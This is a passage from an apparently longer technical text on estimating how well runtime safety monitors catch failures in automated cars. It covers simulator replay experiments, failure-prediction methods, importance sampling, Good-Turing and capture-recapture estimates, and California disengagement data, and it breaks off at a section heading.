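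Terrosi and colleagues record the controller's actions as well as the starting conditions, and replay both with the monitor on. If they only drove the route again, a false alarm early in the run could slow the car, so that it reached the crossing after the pedestrian had left. The monitor would then be credited with averting a crash it never detected. During the replay, they log every alarm but keep the emergency brakes disconnected until two seconds before the crash. From then on, an alarm makes the car brake. They count any earlier alarm as false.

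They chose two seconds to allow for the car's top speed of 50 km/h, the time needed to detect the hazard and the braking distance. At that speed, the car covers about 28 metres in two seconds. If the car needs 12 metres to stop, as in the earlier braking example, the monitor has about 1.1 seconds to raise the alarm.

This method makes the monitor look harmless because its false alarms never trigger the brakes. In one set of runs, 0.6 per cent of the time steps had a false alarm. At ten steps per second, that is one every 17 seconds on average, though the alarms may have come in bursts. Terrosi and colleagues note that hard braking can cause a car behind to hit the vehicle, which has happened often in road tests of some automated cars. An engineer could check for this by also replaying the runs that ended safely, with the monitor connected to the brakes throughout, and counting any new crashes.

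### A safer controller in a less safe car

Terrosi and colleagues used paired runs in CARLA, an open-source simulator of city driving, to test how a monitor's coverage changes as the controller keeps learning. The controller was a single neural network that learned to drive by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). The monitor contained no machine learning. It compared two consecutive lidar scans to estimate how fast the car was approaching an object, and braked if the object was too close for that speed.

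They saved the controller at five points in its training, called checkpoints, and tested each one on the same 2,400 scenarios. These combined 150 starting points, four levels of traffic and four random seeds, which fix the simulator's random choices. The default traffic was 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles. The table compares the second checkpoint with the fifth:

| Traffic | Crashes per km without monitor (2nd / 5th) | Coverage (2nd / 5th) | Crashes per km with monitor (2nd / 5th) |
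| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Default | 0.50 / 0.29 | 76% / 57% | 0.120 / 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 / 0.32 | 73% / 54% | 0.130 / 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 / 0.51 | 75% / 60% | 0.173 / 0.204 |
| Twice both | 0.74 / 0.55 | 74% / 60% | 0.192 / 0.220 |

With twice as many vehicles, the fifth checkpoint crashed 26 per cent less often than the second when it drove alone, but 18 per cent more often when the monitor was active. The extra training had removed many of the crashes that the monitor could prevent but led to more crashes that it could not prevent.

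An engineer who measured coverage at the second checkpoint and assumed that it still held at the fifth would have predicted an average of 0.107 crashes per kilometre across the four traffic levels. The true average was 0.174, so the prediction would have been 39 per cent too low. At the individual traffic levels, the error would have been between 35 and 44 per cent.

Training still helped overall, but unevenly. The first checkpoint crashed 0.95 times per kilometre alone and 0.228 times with the monitor in default traffic, and the fifth was much safer in both cases. The third checkpoint drove less safely than the second, even without the monitor.

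Each checkpoint made 600 runs at each traffic level. If nearly all of them ended in a crash, the fall in coverage from 76 to 57 per cent is far too large to be due to chance. The 18 per cent rise in crashes is less certain, since chance could produce a difference that large at a single level about one time in ten. But with the monitor, the fifth checkpoint did worse than the second at all four levels, so chance is a less likely explanation.

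Terrosi and colleagues do not expect their numbers to apply to real cars. Their controller was immature, and even the fifth checkpoint crashed about every 3.4 kilometres in default traffic. They regard the result as proof that better training can make a monitored car less safe, but not as evidence of how often it does. They also treated all crashes equally, so hitting a fence at 10 km/h counted as much as hitting a group of pedestrians at 50 km/h. They propose repeating the experiment with better-trained controllers and several training runs, and testing whether coverage would fall further if the controller learned from the monitor's alarms, but no such follow-up seems to have appeared.

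They conclude that developers have to test the controller and monitor together after every change to the controller. This mostly takes computing time in a simulator, but on the road it could mean starting the tests again after each round of training.

### Detection time

*Dual Stress* (2026) shows how much the deadline for an alarm can affect estimated coverage. Its 2,000 simulated scenarios for a navigation system included 309 collisions that braking could still have prevented. Two kinds of alarm, one based on distance and the other on a measure called stress, together gave a timely warning in 231 of them. In the other 78, at least one alarm went off, but too late, typically by 0.05 seconds. Counting these late alarms as detections would raise the coverage estimate from 75 to 100 per cent.

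The better monitor can also depend on how much warning the car needs. The stress alarm caught more of the preventable collisions when the car needed less than about 0.45 seconds of warning. The distance alarms caught more when it needed more than about half a second, because they were good at detecting threats visible well in advance.

Some researchers report the average warning time instead. For example, *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) counts a missed event as a warning time of zero and averages over all events. This penalises misses, but monitors with very different coverage can have the same average. Suppose one monitor warns four seconds ahead of half the crashes and misses the rest, while another warns two seconds ahead of every crash. Both average two seconds, but if the car needs 1.5 seconds of warning, the first monitor's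 coverage is 50 per cent and the second's is 100 per cent.

Engineers also have to decide which crashes to include in the denominator. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) counts a simulated collision as preventable only if the need to brake arises at least v/6 + 0.4 seconds before contact, where v is the car's speed in metres per second. It excludes side and rear impacts. At 50 km/h the minimum is 2.7 seconds, so a collision with a pedestrian who steps out two seconds before impact would not count, whereas Terrosi and colleagues count every crash.

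Suppose a car would have 100 crashes without a monitor, 60 of them preventable, and a braking monitor prevents 45. The monitor's coverage is 75 per cent of the preventable crashes and 45 per cent of all crashes. The higher figure is useful for judging a braking monitor, because no such monitor could have prevented the other 40 crashes. But an engineer who wants the car's accident rate has to use the lower one. A monitor that slowed the car when visibility was poor might also prevent some of the 40 crashes that a monitor cannot prevent if it waits for a pedestrian to appear.

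Even among avoidable collisions, coverage can vary widely with the type of collision. The emergency-braking monitor in *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) commanded braking in 99.95 per cent of avoidable collisions with a vehicle ahead, but in only 75.80 per cent of those with crossing traffic. If both types were equally common, the overall figure would be about 88 per cent. These percentages measure how often the monitor commanded braking, so the share of collisions averted may be lower.

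The same tests provide little information about false alarms in traffic behind another vehicle, because almost every simulated approach required braking. Only 18 runs did not, and the monitor braked in 4 of them. The 95 per cent confidence interval for that false alarm rate is about 9 to 45 per cent.

### Choosing the scenarios

Engineers usually start from the operational design domain and list the conditions that can vary, such as light, weather, clothing and the pedestrian's speed. Each scenario is one combination of values. The simplest method is to draw the values at random, at the frequencies found on the road. The share of crashes that the monitor averts is then a direct estimate of its coverage in service, but a reasonably good car rarely crashes, so a precise estimate takes many simulations.

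*Check Your Blind Spots* tested five ways of running a car's object detector in 465 simulated drives each, and counted between two and eight preventable collisions for each. If a monitor prevented six of eight collisions, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its coverage would run from about 41 to 93 per cent.

Another method is to cover the conditions evenly. Four conditions with three values each have 81 combinations. With combinatorial sampling, an engineer can choose nine scenarios in which every pair of values, such as "night" with "fog", occurs together once. This is efficient if one or two conditions are enough to cause a failure. But the nine scenarios include only a third of the triples, so the test will probably miss a failure that occurs only when someone in a dark coat walks through fog at night.

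A test can also cover every listed condition and still miss an important one. *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) claims 100 per cent coverage of its parameter space in tests of CARLA's built-in autopilot, but that space includes only the conditions the researchers defined.

Engineers can find many more failures by searching for them than by testing at random. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri and Stocco, 2025) describes Foresee, a tool that looks for near misses in simulated drives and then varies the conditions slightly around each one. Foresee exposed 129 per cent more failures than random testing and was about 2.5 times as fast. However, crashes found this way may be easier to avert than others, because braking slightly earlier could be enough. A monitor's coverage might therefore be higher for these crashes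 than for crashes in general.

A search can also vary the object detector's output together with the scenario. The method in *Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search* (2023) does this to look for the point at which the car gets too close to the vehicle in front. This can help engineers separate dangerous detector errors from harmless ones, but it does not measure how often the real detector makes either kind.

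### From search results to road rates

A search is meant to produce failures more often than ordinary driving does, so its failure rate is a poor guide to the rate on the road. In the experiment behind *survAIval* (2023), one person drove through CARLA seeing only the output of a neural network that labels each part of the scene. A second person saw the original image and intervened when necessary. With a poorly trained network, this produced a difficult case every 3.34 kilometres. The paper estimates from accidents in road tests that automated vehicles behave wrongly at least once every 775,335 kilometres, which is about 230,000 times as far.

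If engineers know how much more often they tested each kind of scenario than it occurs on the road, they can correct for the difference. This is called importance sampling. Let p(x) be the probability of scenario x on the road and q(x) its probability in the test. Each run then gets the weight

w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

and the estimates for n runs are

crash rate = (sum of w over all crashes) / n

coverage = (sum of w over averted crashes) / (sum of w over all crashes)

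Suppose an engineer makes 10,000 runs, most of them at night because the detector fails more often then:

| Scenario | Share on the road | Share in the test | Weight | Crashes without monitor | Crashes averted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Day | 90% | 30% | 3 | 10 | 9 |
| Clear night | 9% | 30% | 0.3 | 100 | 80 |
| Foggy night | 1% | 40% | 0.025 | 1,000 | 300 |

Without weights, the car crashes in 11.1 per cent of the runs and the monitor averts 389 of 1,110 crashes, or 35 per cent. With weights, the crashes add up to 30 + 30 + 25 = 85, a crash rate of 0.85 per cent, and the weighted total of averted crashes is 27 + 24 + 7.5 = 58.5, so coverage is 69 per cent. The unweighted test overstates the crash rate by a factor of 13 and understates coverage by about half. If the monitor had been better in fog than by day, the unweighted coverage would have been too high.

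The weighted estimate is less precise than you would expect from 1,110 crashes, because the ten daytime crashes make up more than a third of the weighted total. If the monitor had averted seven of them instead of nine, coverage would be 62 per cent, whereas two fewer averted crashes on foggy nights would have made almost no difference. The engineer should therefore use the next few thousand runs to simulate daytime driving, even though it produces few crashes.

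The result also depends on how accurately the engineer knows the frequency of each driving condition. If foggy nights account for 3 per cent of driving instead of 1 per cent, and daytime for 88 per cent, the same runs give a coverage of 54 per cent. More simulations would not reveal an error in these frequencies, because p(x) has to come from traffic and weather records.

Two other problems are harder to correct. First, a tool like Foresee chooses new scenarios based on earlier results, so the engineer may be unable to calculate q(x). One solution is to use the search only to find where failures occur, then fix the test proportions and run a new sample. The second problem arises when a scenario can occur on the road but has no chance of appearing in the test. Weighting the test results cannot account for failures in that scenario.

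### Failure predictors for driving

Most published monitors for simulated driving are failure predictors, meant to warn some seconds before the car crashes or leaves the road. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco and Calzana, 2019) describes one of the best known, SelfOracle, which uses an autoencoder trained on images of sunny driving. The developers set the alarm threshold by fitting a probability distribution to the reconstruction errors in normal driving and choosing an acceptable false-alarm rate, such as 5 per cent.

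The tests of SelfOracle used recordings of three steering networks on three simulated tracks, in sunshine and with darkness, rain, snow or fog. An alarm counted as a success only if it came during a period of about three seconds that ended more than four seconds before the failure. The best version predicted 405 of 526 failures, or 77 per cent. Its false alarm rate was 4.6 per cent in sunshine and 12 per cent in the unusual conditions. The paper's introduction gives 1 per cent for normal driving, which does not match its table of results. A stricter threshold cut the false alarm rate in sunshine to 0.2 per cent, but it also cut the share of failures predicted to 56 per cent.

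Stocco and Calzana report that SelfOracle's predictions remained good up to six seconds before a failure, but they advise caution about this result. Their tracks had a lot of bad weather, which could set off an alarm at almost any time. An alarm six seconds before a failure may therefore have been a response to the weather rather than a sign that the car was about to leave the road.

Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, compared SelfOracle with several later methods. ThirdEye calculates which pixels most affect the steering command and raises an alarm when this pattern changes unusually fast. A deep ensemble consists of several networks with the same design, trained from different random starting points, and treats disagreement among them as a warning. The table lists the share of failures that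 each method predicted at different times before the car left the road, and its average precision:

| Method | 1 second before | 2 seconds before | 3 seconds before | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deep ensemble of 50 networks | 100% | 99% | 84% | 96% |
| Deep ensemble of 5 networks | 100% | 97% | 84% | 78% |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 32 samples | 98% | 95% | 83% | 37% |
| ThirdEye | 93% | 89% | 82% | 24% |
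| SelfOracle | 94% | 79% | 64% | 60% |

Earlier work in the same simulator found that three seconds is enough to avoid a failure at 30 miles per hour, the car's constant speed. The last of the three warning times is therefore the relevant one, and at that time even the best ensembles missed more than a tenth of the failures. Computation also takes up some of the warning time. The ensemble of five needed 2.5 milliseconds per image, while ThirdEye took about 105 times as long as the ensembles.

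These averages give equal weight to three sets of failures: those in severe weather, those in milder weather and those of mutants of the steering network. SelfOracle predicted 95 per cent of the failures in severe weather but only 57 per cent of the mutants' failures. The mutants drove in sunshine, so the camera images looked normal until the car was close to leaving the road. SelfOracle's coverage in service would therefore depend heavily on how common each kind of failure was.

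The ranking is also less certain than it looks in the table. ThirdEye's developers found it clearly better than SelfOracle on the same three sets, but Grewal and colleagues found the reverse when they counted both false alarms and missed failures. They also divided the recordings into time windows differently and tried more alarm thresholds, which may explain the difference. They report each method at the threshold that worked best in the test, so all the results are probably somewhat optimistic.

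Neither study connected the alarms to the brakes. To turn these detection rates into coverage as Terrosi and colleagues define it, researchers would have to replay the failures and let each alarm slow the car. Slowing down would probably prevent many departures from the road, but slowing down for a false alarm could be dangerous if another car were following closely.

More recent work has moved towards complete driving systems. *EvoEye* (2026) tests its monitor on Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, and compares it with an autoencoder monitor inspired by SelfOracle. Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2025), in *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, forecast a measure of the whole system's safety. Their approach is meant for developers with limited access to the learned component's training data and internal workings.

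Developers can also choose a detection rate in advance. *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) sets a target of 90 per cent for a monitor that uses a vision-language model, a network that processes both images and text, to judge planned paths in the CARLA driving simulator. The developers adjust the alarm threshold on known examples of paths that lead to collisions. The monitor detected only 67 to 71 per cent of unsafe paths when one threshold rule was used for safe and unsafe paths instead of a separate correction for each. The statistical argument for the target depends on new paths coming from the same mix of situations as the known examples. If the known examples come from a failure search, the 90 per cent applies to the failures that the search tends to find.

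## Statistical estimates for failure modes nobody has listed

Engineers can also record dangerous failures as they occur in ordinary driving, replay each one to the monitor and count how many it detects. If the recorded failures are a fair sample, nobody has to list the kinds of failure in advance. The engineers only have to decide how large the sample should be.

Suppose the monitor detects every failure in the sample. If its true coverage is C and the n failures are independent, the probability of this result is Cⁿ. A monitor with 90 per cent coverage would detect ten failures in a row about 35 per cent of the time, so ten detections are weak evidence of anything better. To show with 95 per cent confidence that coverage is at least C, engineers need enough failures to bring Cⁿ down to 0.05:

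n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln C

| Claimed coverage | Failures needed, none missed | Failures needed, one missed | Hours of driving for the zero-miss sample, at one failure per 1,000 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 6 | 10 | 6,000 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 29,000 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 299,000 |

A hundred cars that each drive 400 hours a year would need about seven and a half years to reach 299,000 hours. If the developers cut the detector's failure rate to a tenth, collecting the same number of failures would take ten times as long. The test is also hard to pass. A monitor with 99 per cent coverage has only a 5 per cent chance of detecting all 299 failures, and even one with 99.9 per cent coverage misses at least one about a quarter of the time.

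The same mathematics applies to whole cars, but the distances are longer. Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, use the 2015 rate for New York taxis, which was one fatal or serious crash per 134 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an automated car is at least as safe, its developers would have to drive it 401.4 million miles without such a crash. Testing a monitor takes less driving because a dangerous failure counts even if nobody gets hurt.

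### New kinds of failure

Developers usually study the failures they collect, adjust the monitor until it catches them, and then test it on new examples of the same kinds. Suppose they sort 200 dangerous failures into kinds, and the adjusted monitor detects 99 per cent of new examples of those kinds. This figure does not cover any kind of failure that was missing from the 200.

Engineers can estimate how often such kinds will occur with a formula named after the statistician I. J. Good, who published it in 1953, and Alan Turing:

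probability that the next failure is of a new kind ≈ (kinds seen exactly once) / (failures seen)

This works because we can treat each of the 200 failures in turn as the new one and check whether its kind appears among the other 199. If 12 kinds occurred only once, 12 of the 200 failures, or 6 per cent, have no match. The next failure should have roughly the same chance of being a new kind.

The other 94 per cent of future failures belong to known kinds, of which the monitor detects 99 per cent. Its total coverage is therefore between 93.1 per cent (0.94 × 99), if it misses every failure of a new kind, and 99.1 per cent, if it detects them all. The range is actually wider, because the 6 per cent is an estimate. If another six kinds occurred exactly twice, a common approximation gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 1 to 11 per cent, and the lowest plausible coverage falls to about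 88 per cent.

Engineers can narrow the range if they kept a record of what the monitor did before they adjusted it. Suppose the original monitor caught 9 of the 12 failures that were each the only one of its kind. It would then probably catch about 75 per cent of failures of new kinds, which puts total coverage at 97.6 per cent. With only 12 failures, the true rate for new kinds could easily be 50 or 90 per cent, but the record is still direct evidence of how well the monitor detects them.

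### Software testing as species discovery

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies these statistics to fuzzing, in which a tool feeds millions of random inputs to a program and looks for crashes. Böhme borrowed them from ecologists, who use them to estimate how many species live in a rainforest from a limited sample of animals. Each input corresponds to an animal, and each path through the program's code to a species.

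In one test, the fuzzer ran on libjpeg-turbo, a library that decodes images. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had occurred exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, 95 paths had occurred exactly once, and the estimate was about 0.8 in a million. No input had crashed the program. Because a first crash would count as a new species, the estimates are also upper bounds on the probability that the next input causes one.

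Estimating how many unseen kinds remain is harder than estimating how often they will occur. Böhme uses a formula called Chao1, which estimates the number as f₁²/(2f₂), where f₁ kinds have occurred once and f₂ have occurred twice. After 12 hours, the formula gave a total of about 6,370 paths. After 24 hours it gave about 5,200, which was too low, because the fuzzer had found 5,392 by the end of the week. For the pedestrian detector, 12 kinds seen once and six seen twice suggest about 12 unseen kinds. That number deserves little weight, but engineers don't need it to estimate coverage, which depends on how often the unseen kinds occur.

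The fuzzer builds on earlier inputs that found new paths instead of drawing inputs at random, which can make predictions inaccurate. Ten minutes into the run, the fuzzer had executed 70.5 per cent of the program's statements. The method predicted 71.7 per cent after 15 minutes, but the true figure was 83.3 per cent. In tests on six programs, Böhme nevertheless found that the estimates became more accurate as the fuzzer tried more inputs.

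He also points out that such claims apply only to inputs the fuzzer can generate. A collection of detector failures has a similar limit. If the engineers learn about failures only from drivers' complaints, they can use the 12 kinds in 200 reports to estimate how often drivers will complain about something new, but the estimate leaves out failures that drivers never notice.

### Estimating the total from two detectors

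Ecologists use capture-recapture to estimate how many animals they have missed. They catch some fish in a lake, mark them and let them go. Later they catch more fish and count how many are marked. If 80 per cent of the second catch is marked, the first catch probably included about 80 per cent of all the fish in the lake.

Engineers can do the same with two detectors of failures. Suppose the car's monitor analyses camera images, while a separate lidar check runs silently in the background. After people have removed the false alarms, the monitor has found 80 dangerous failures, the lidar check has found 60, and 48 of these are the same. The estimated total is

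(80 × 60) / 48 = 100

The monitor found 48 of the lidar check's 60 failures, or 80 per cent. If those 60 are typical, the monitor also detects about 80 per cent of all failures. It found 80 failures in total, so there were about 100 overall. The two detectors together found 92, so about eight escaped both. With only 60 failures to compare, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the monitor's coverage is about 68 to 88 per cent.

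This estimate assumes that the two detectors succeed independently. If some failures are harder than others for both, the result is too high. Suppose there are 100 failures, 50 easy and 50 hard, and each detector finds 90 per cent of the easy ones and 30 per cent of the hard ones. Each then finds 60. If their successes are independent within each group, they have 45 in common. The formula gives a total of 80 failures and a coverage of 75 per cent, but the true coverage is 60 per cent. In general,

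estimated coverage = true coverage + covariance / (share found by the other detector)

Here that is 0.60 + 0.09/0.60, or 0.75. This is the same covariance as in Littlewood and Miller's formula for two channels.

Failures that neither detector can find distort the estimate most. Suppose lorry spray caused another 50 failures by blinding both the camera and the lidar. The counts would still be 80, 60 and 48, and the formula would still give 80 per cent, although the monitor would have caught only 80 of 150 failures, or 53 per cent. No analysis of the counts could distinguish the two cases. A negative correlation between the detectors would make the estimate too low, but a positive one seems more likely when both work in the same weather.

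The best method to pair with the monitor is therefore full human review of a random sample of driving hours. Random sampling doesn't depend on how hard the failures are to detect, so the correlation disappears, except for failures that the reviewers overlook. But if the car fails once per 1,000 hours, people must review about 60,000 hours to find 60 failures.

### Complete lists and heavy tails

Another approach is to show that a list of traffic scenarios is complete. Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, treat this as a coupon-collector problem, like working out how many packets of football stickers a child has to buy to get every player. They start with the known types of scenario, such as "lane change", and the frequency of each in recorded driving. They then add one hypothetical unseen type with an assumed probability,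 and simulate how many recorded scenarios it would take to see every type at least once.

One of their examples has 45 known types of motorway scenario in 50,000 recordings. If an imaginary 46th type makes up one scenario in 10,000, a 99 per cent chance of seeing all 46 types requires 46,561 recordings. The engineers have enough to be 99 per cent confident that no type this common is missing. If the type makes up one scenario in 100,000, they need 512,982 recordings and have to collect more. The number of known types hardly matters when the missing one is much rarer than the others. At 99 per cent confidence, the zero-miss formula gives almost the same answer for the one-in-10,000 type, about 46,050 recordings.

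Three of the four sets of frequencies in the paper are fictional, and Hauer and colleagues acknowledge that the missing type's probability is difficult to choose in advance. Limiting the probability of each missing type also does not limit their combined probability. Suppose traffic included 1,000 further types that each made up one scenario in 100,000. The 50,000 recordings would contain about 390 of them. The other 610 would together account for 0.6 per cent of traffic, even though each is ten times rarer than the type the engineers ruled out. The Good-Turing formula would give the right total because about 300 types would occur exactly once in the recordings.

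Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, shows what such rare events could mean for road testing. He imagines two cars that each meet an unsafe surprise once per million miles and that both complete a billion miles of tests. The last row below adds the Good-Turing estimate:

| | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How often each kind occurs | Once per 100 million miles | Once per 100 billion miles |
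| Kinds seen in the tests | Nearly all, about ten times each | About 1% |
| Miles per surprise after fixing every kind seen | Very many | 1.01 million |
| Chance that the next surprise is of a new kind | Almost zero | 99% |

With 100,000 kinds, the distribution has a heavy tail, which means that events too rare to appear in testing make up a large part of the total. Fixing a thousand bugs would then make the car only 1 per cent safer. The same applies to a monitor if its developers add a rule for each kind of failure they see. The rules would catch nearly all later surprises in the car with 100 kinds, but only about 1 per cent in the car with 100,000. ISO 21448 aims to shrink the class of unknown hazardous scenarios. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) similarly concludes that a heavy tail might make it too expensive to find enough of these scenarios to be highly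 confident of safety.

The evidence for a heavy tail in road traffic is still mostly indirect, and Koopman's slide on the distribution has a question mark after "heavy tail". Ordinary software does seem to have one. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60 per cent of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Koopman writes in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that companies have spent tens of billions of dollars and realised that they cannot catch every rare case. He thinks catching enough of them is easily a decade away, if it is possible at all. This is an experienced engineer's judgement, not a measurement. A company with a large fleet could provide better evidence by publishing how many kinds of failure it has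 seen exactly once.

### Combining tests with earlier evidence

Engineers can reduce the test driving they need if they already know something about the system. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) multiplies the rate of a triggering condition by the probability that it leads to the hazardous behaviour, as in the earlier calculation for hooded coats. For example, an emergency braking system brakes needlessly only after it has wrongly predicted a collision. Suppose wrong predictions occur once per 100 hours and one in 1,000 of them leads to braking, so needless braking occurs once per 100,000 hours. Engineers can measure the rate of wrong predictions fairly quickly. But confirming the one in 1,000 with 95 per cent confidence takes about 3,000 wrong predictions without braking, or 300,000 hours, which is as long as measuring needless braking directly.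 The method therefore saves driving only if engineers can estimate the probability that a wrong prediction leads to braking from other data, such as by running the current software on recordings from an older system. It doesn't help with triggers nobody has thought of.

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and Flynn, 2019) uses conservative Bayesian inference, which does not require a list of triggers. Ordinary Bayesian inference starts with a prior, a probability for every possible value of the unknown quantity, and updates it with test results. Few engineers could justify such a detailed prior. The conservative version requires them to state only what they can defend, such as "we are 90 per cent confident that coverage is at least 99.9 per cent". It then gives the least favourable result from all the priors consistent with that statement.

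Zhao, Robu and Flynn apply the method to accident rates, but it works for coverage too. Let θ be the engineers' confidence, before testing, that coverage is at least 99.9 per cent. In the least favourable case, coverage is exactly 99.9 per cent if they are right and just under 99 per cent if they are wrong. After n failures with no misses, their confidence that coverage is at least 99 per cent is therefore at least

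θ × 0.999ⁿ / [θ × 0.999ⁿ + (1 − θ) × 0.99ⁿ]

| Confidence before testing (θ) | Failures needed, none missed, to reach 95% |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 326 |
| 80% | 173 |
| 90% | 83 |
| 95% | 0 |

Strong earlier evidence reduces the sample from the usual 299 failures to 83, but with weak evidence the conservative method needs a larger sample than the simple one. In the last row, the engineers already have the required confidence before running a test. A single miss can undo the benefit of earlier evidence. In the least favourable reading, the engineers' 90 per cent confidence was confidence that the monitor was perfect, which the miss disproves. Their guaranteed confidence then drops to zero unless they can also justify a lower limit on how often the monitor misses a failure.

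*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), which extends the method, finds that prior knowledge helps a great deal if the design allows strong expectations of safety before road testing, but that machine learning rules out most of the established ways to gain such confidence. Simple, proven code could justify a high θ, at least for faults in the code. A learned monitor hardly could, because failures of machine-learning models are too easy to find, as Bensalem and colleagues observe. Conservative Bayesian inference therefore helps least with the monitors whose coverage is hardest to establish.

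Developers can also try to extrapolate from steady improvement using reliability growth models, which project the trend in failures as bugs are fixed. Zhao, Robu and Flynn fitted these models to 51 months of data on how often human drivers took over from Waymo's cars, and consider them useful for planning tests. In the 2025 paper, Zhao and colleagues warn that such models are especially problematic for highly reliable software and can occasionally be seriously wrong.

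### Where the assumptions fail

All these calculations assume that failures are independent, but failures cluster across a fleet as well as across successive images. If 299 failures come from only 30 incidents, each with about ten cars passing the same confusing roadworks, the engineers may have enough evidence to claim 90 per cent coverage but not 99. Repeats also make the Good-Turing estimate of the share of new kinds too low, because a rare kind of failure that ten cars meet on the same day appears ten times instead of once. Engineers can correct for this by counting each incident once, if they can tell which failures belong together. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) instead builds the dependence into conservative Bayesian inference, by adding an unknown probability that a run will fail if the previous run failed.

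The calculations also assume that the future resembles the sample. Hauer and colleagues give the example of a developer who records more and more driving in flat country and never meets scenarios common in the mountains. The Good-Turing estimate could then fall almost to zero, but it would be correct only for flat country. Roads and cars also change over time. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, writes that every software update, perhaps weekly, potentially invalidates earlier driving experience. If the car fails once per 1,000 hours, a fleet of 1,000 cars each driving eight hours a week has about eight failures between weekly updates. Even if the monitor caught all eight, the engineers could claim a coverage of only about 69 per cent for that version.

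The third assumption is that people agree on what counts as one kind of failure. If an engineer files all 200 of the detector's failures under "no box", no kind occurs exactly once, and the estimated chance of a new kind is zero. If a colleague treats every combination of coat, posture, light and street as a separate kind, all 200 are unique and the estimate is 100 per cent. The 6 per cent in the earlier example depended on a choice between these extremes.

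Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) show this effect in *Blind-Spot Mass* with data from wearable motion sensors. They measure the share of operation that falls into states with too few examples in the data. This share rose each time they divided the same 1,533 recordings more finely, from 14 states to 44 and then 78, by adding the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement to the type of activity. In another set of recordings, which they divided more finely still, about 95 per cent of operation fell into states with fewer than five examples. Pal and colleagues present their measure as a Good-Turing method, but they calculated these results directly from the observed frequencies, which give states that never occurred a probability of zero.

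A kind of failure is most useful for estimating a monitor's coverage when the monitor detects all its members about equally well. If the monitor detects nearly all hooded-coat failures by day and almost none at night, "hooded coat" should be split into two kinds. Engineers can check this only for failures they have seen. They can, however, choose the sorting rules before counting and repeat the estimate with a coarser and a finer set of kinds. Suppose the estimated share of failures belonging to unseen kinds is 2 per cent with one set and 20 per cent with the other. A monitor that detects 99 per cent of failures of known kinds could then have a total coverage as low as 97 per cent by the first estimate or 79 per cent by the second.

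## Evidence from deployed systems and from engineers

Cars in service produce real failures in their true proportions, but a failure that the monitor misses is discovered only if a person notices it, another sensor gives a conflicting reading, or the car hits something.

Suppose a fleet has 100 dangerous failures and the monitor catches 60 of them. The coverage that engineers would calculate from their records depends on how many of the other 40 come to light:

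| How misses come to light | Misses recorded | Apparent coverage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An alert test driver notices half of them | 20 | 75% |
| One in twenty leads to a collision | 2 | 97% |
| Nobody finds any | 0 | 100% |

If C is the true coverage and s is the share of misses that somebody discovers, apparent coverage is C / (C + (1 − C)s). Removing the test driver would therefore raise apparent coverage from 75 to 97 per cent without any change to the monitor.

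### Disengagement reports in California

California's records come close to a natural experiment because for years they showed whether the technology or a person (the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger) had ended automated driving. Companies testing automated cars there had to file annual reports covering every "disengagement". The California Code of Regulations, in *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, defined this as switching off automated driving because of a detected failure of the technology or because safety required the test driver to take over at once.

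A disengagement initiated by the car resembles a monitor's alarm, while one initiated by the driver may mean that the car missed a failure. The share of disengagements initiated by the car therefore looks like an estimate of coverage.

*Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) lists several early studies that used this distinction, including one by Banerjee and others from 2018. They sorted disengagements by whether the car, the operator or a planned fault-injection test had initiated them. The same paper cites a 2016 finding that the monthly numbers of automatic and manual disengagements were highly correlated, and interprets this as a sign of the operators' trust in the cars. A simpler explanation is that both numbers rise in months when the cars drive more.

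Khan, LeMaster and Najm (2024), in *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)*, analysed the reports for 2022 and 2023 and summarised an earlier study:

| Reports | Initiated by the car | Initiated by the driver | Car's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2014–2018 (5,731 analysed) | – | – | 25% |
| 2022 | 937 | 7,279 | 11% |
| 2023 | 1,087 | 5,495 | 17% |

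The 2023 figures add up to 20 more than the published total, which barely affects the share. The first row covers less than 4 per cent of the 159,840 disengagements in that period. The researchers excluded about 147,000 reports from two companies because those companies described every intervention by a driver only as "operator takeover".

The last annual reports cover December 2024 to November 2025. Test cars drove more than nine million miles in that period, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' announcement *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), which does not include the number of disengagements the cars initiated. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, calculates from the new data that Nuro's cars drove 646 miles per disengagement in 2025, down from 2,044 in 2024. Worse software, harder roads or more cautious drivers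 could explain the drop.

### Why the car's share is not its coverage

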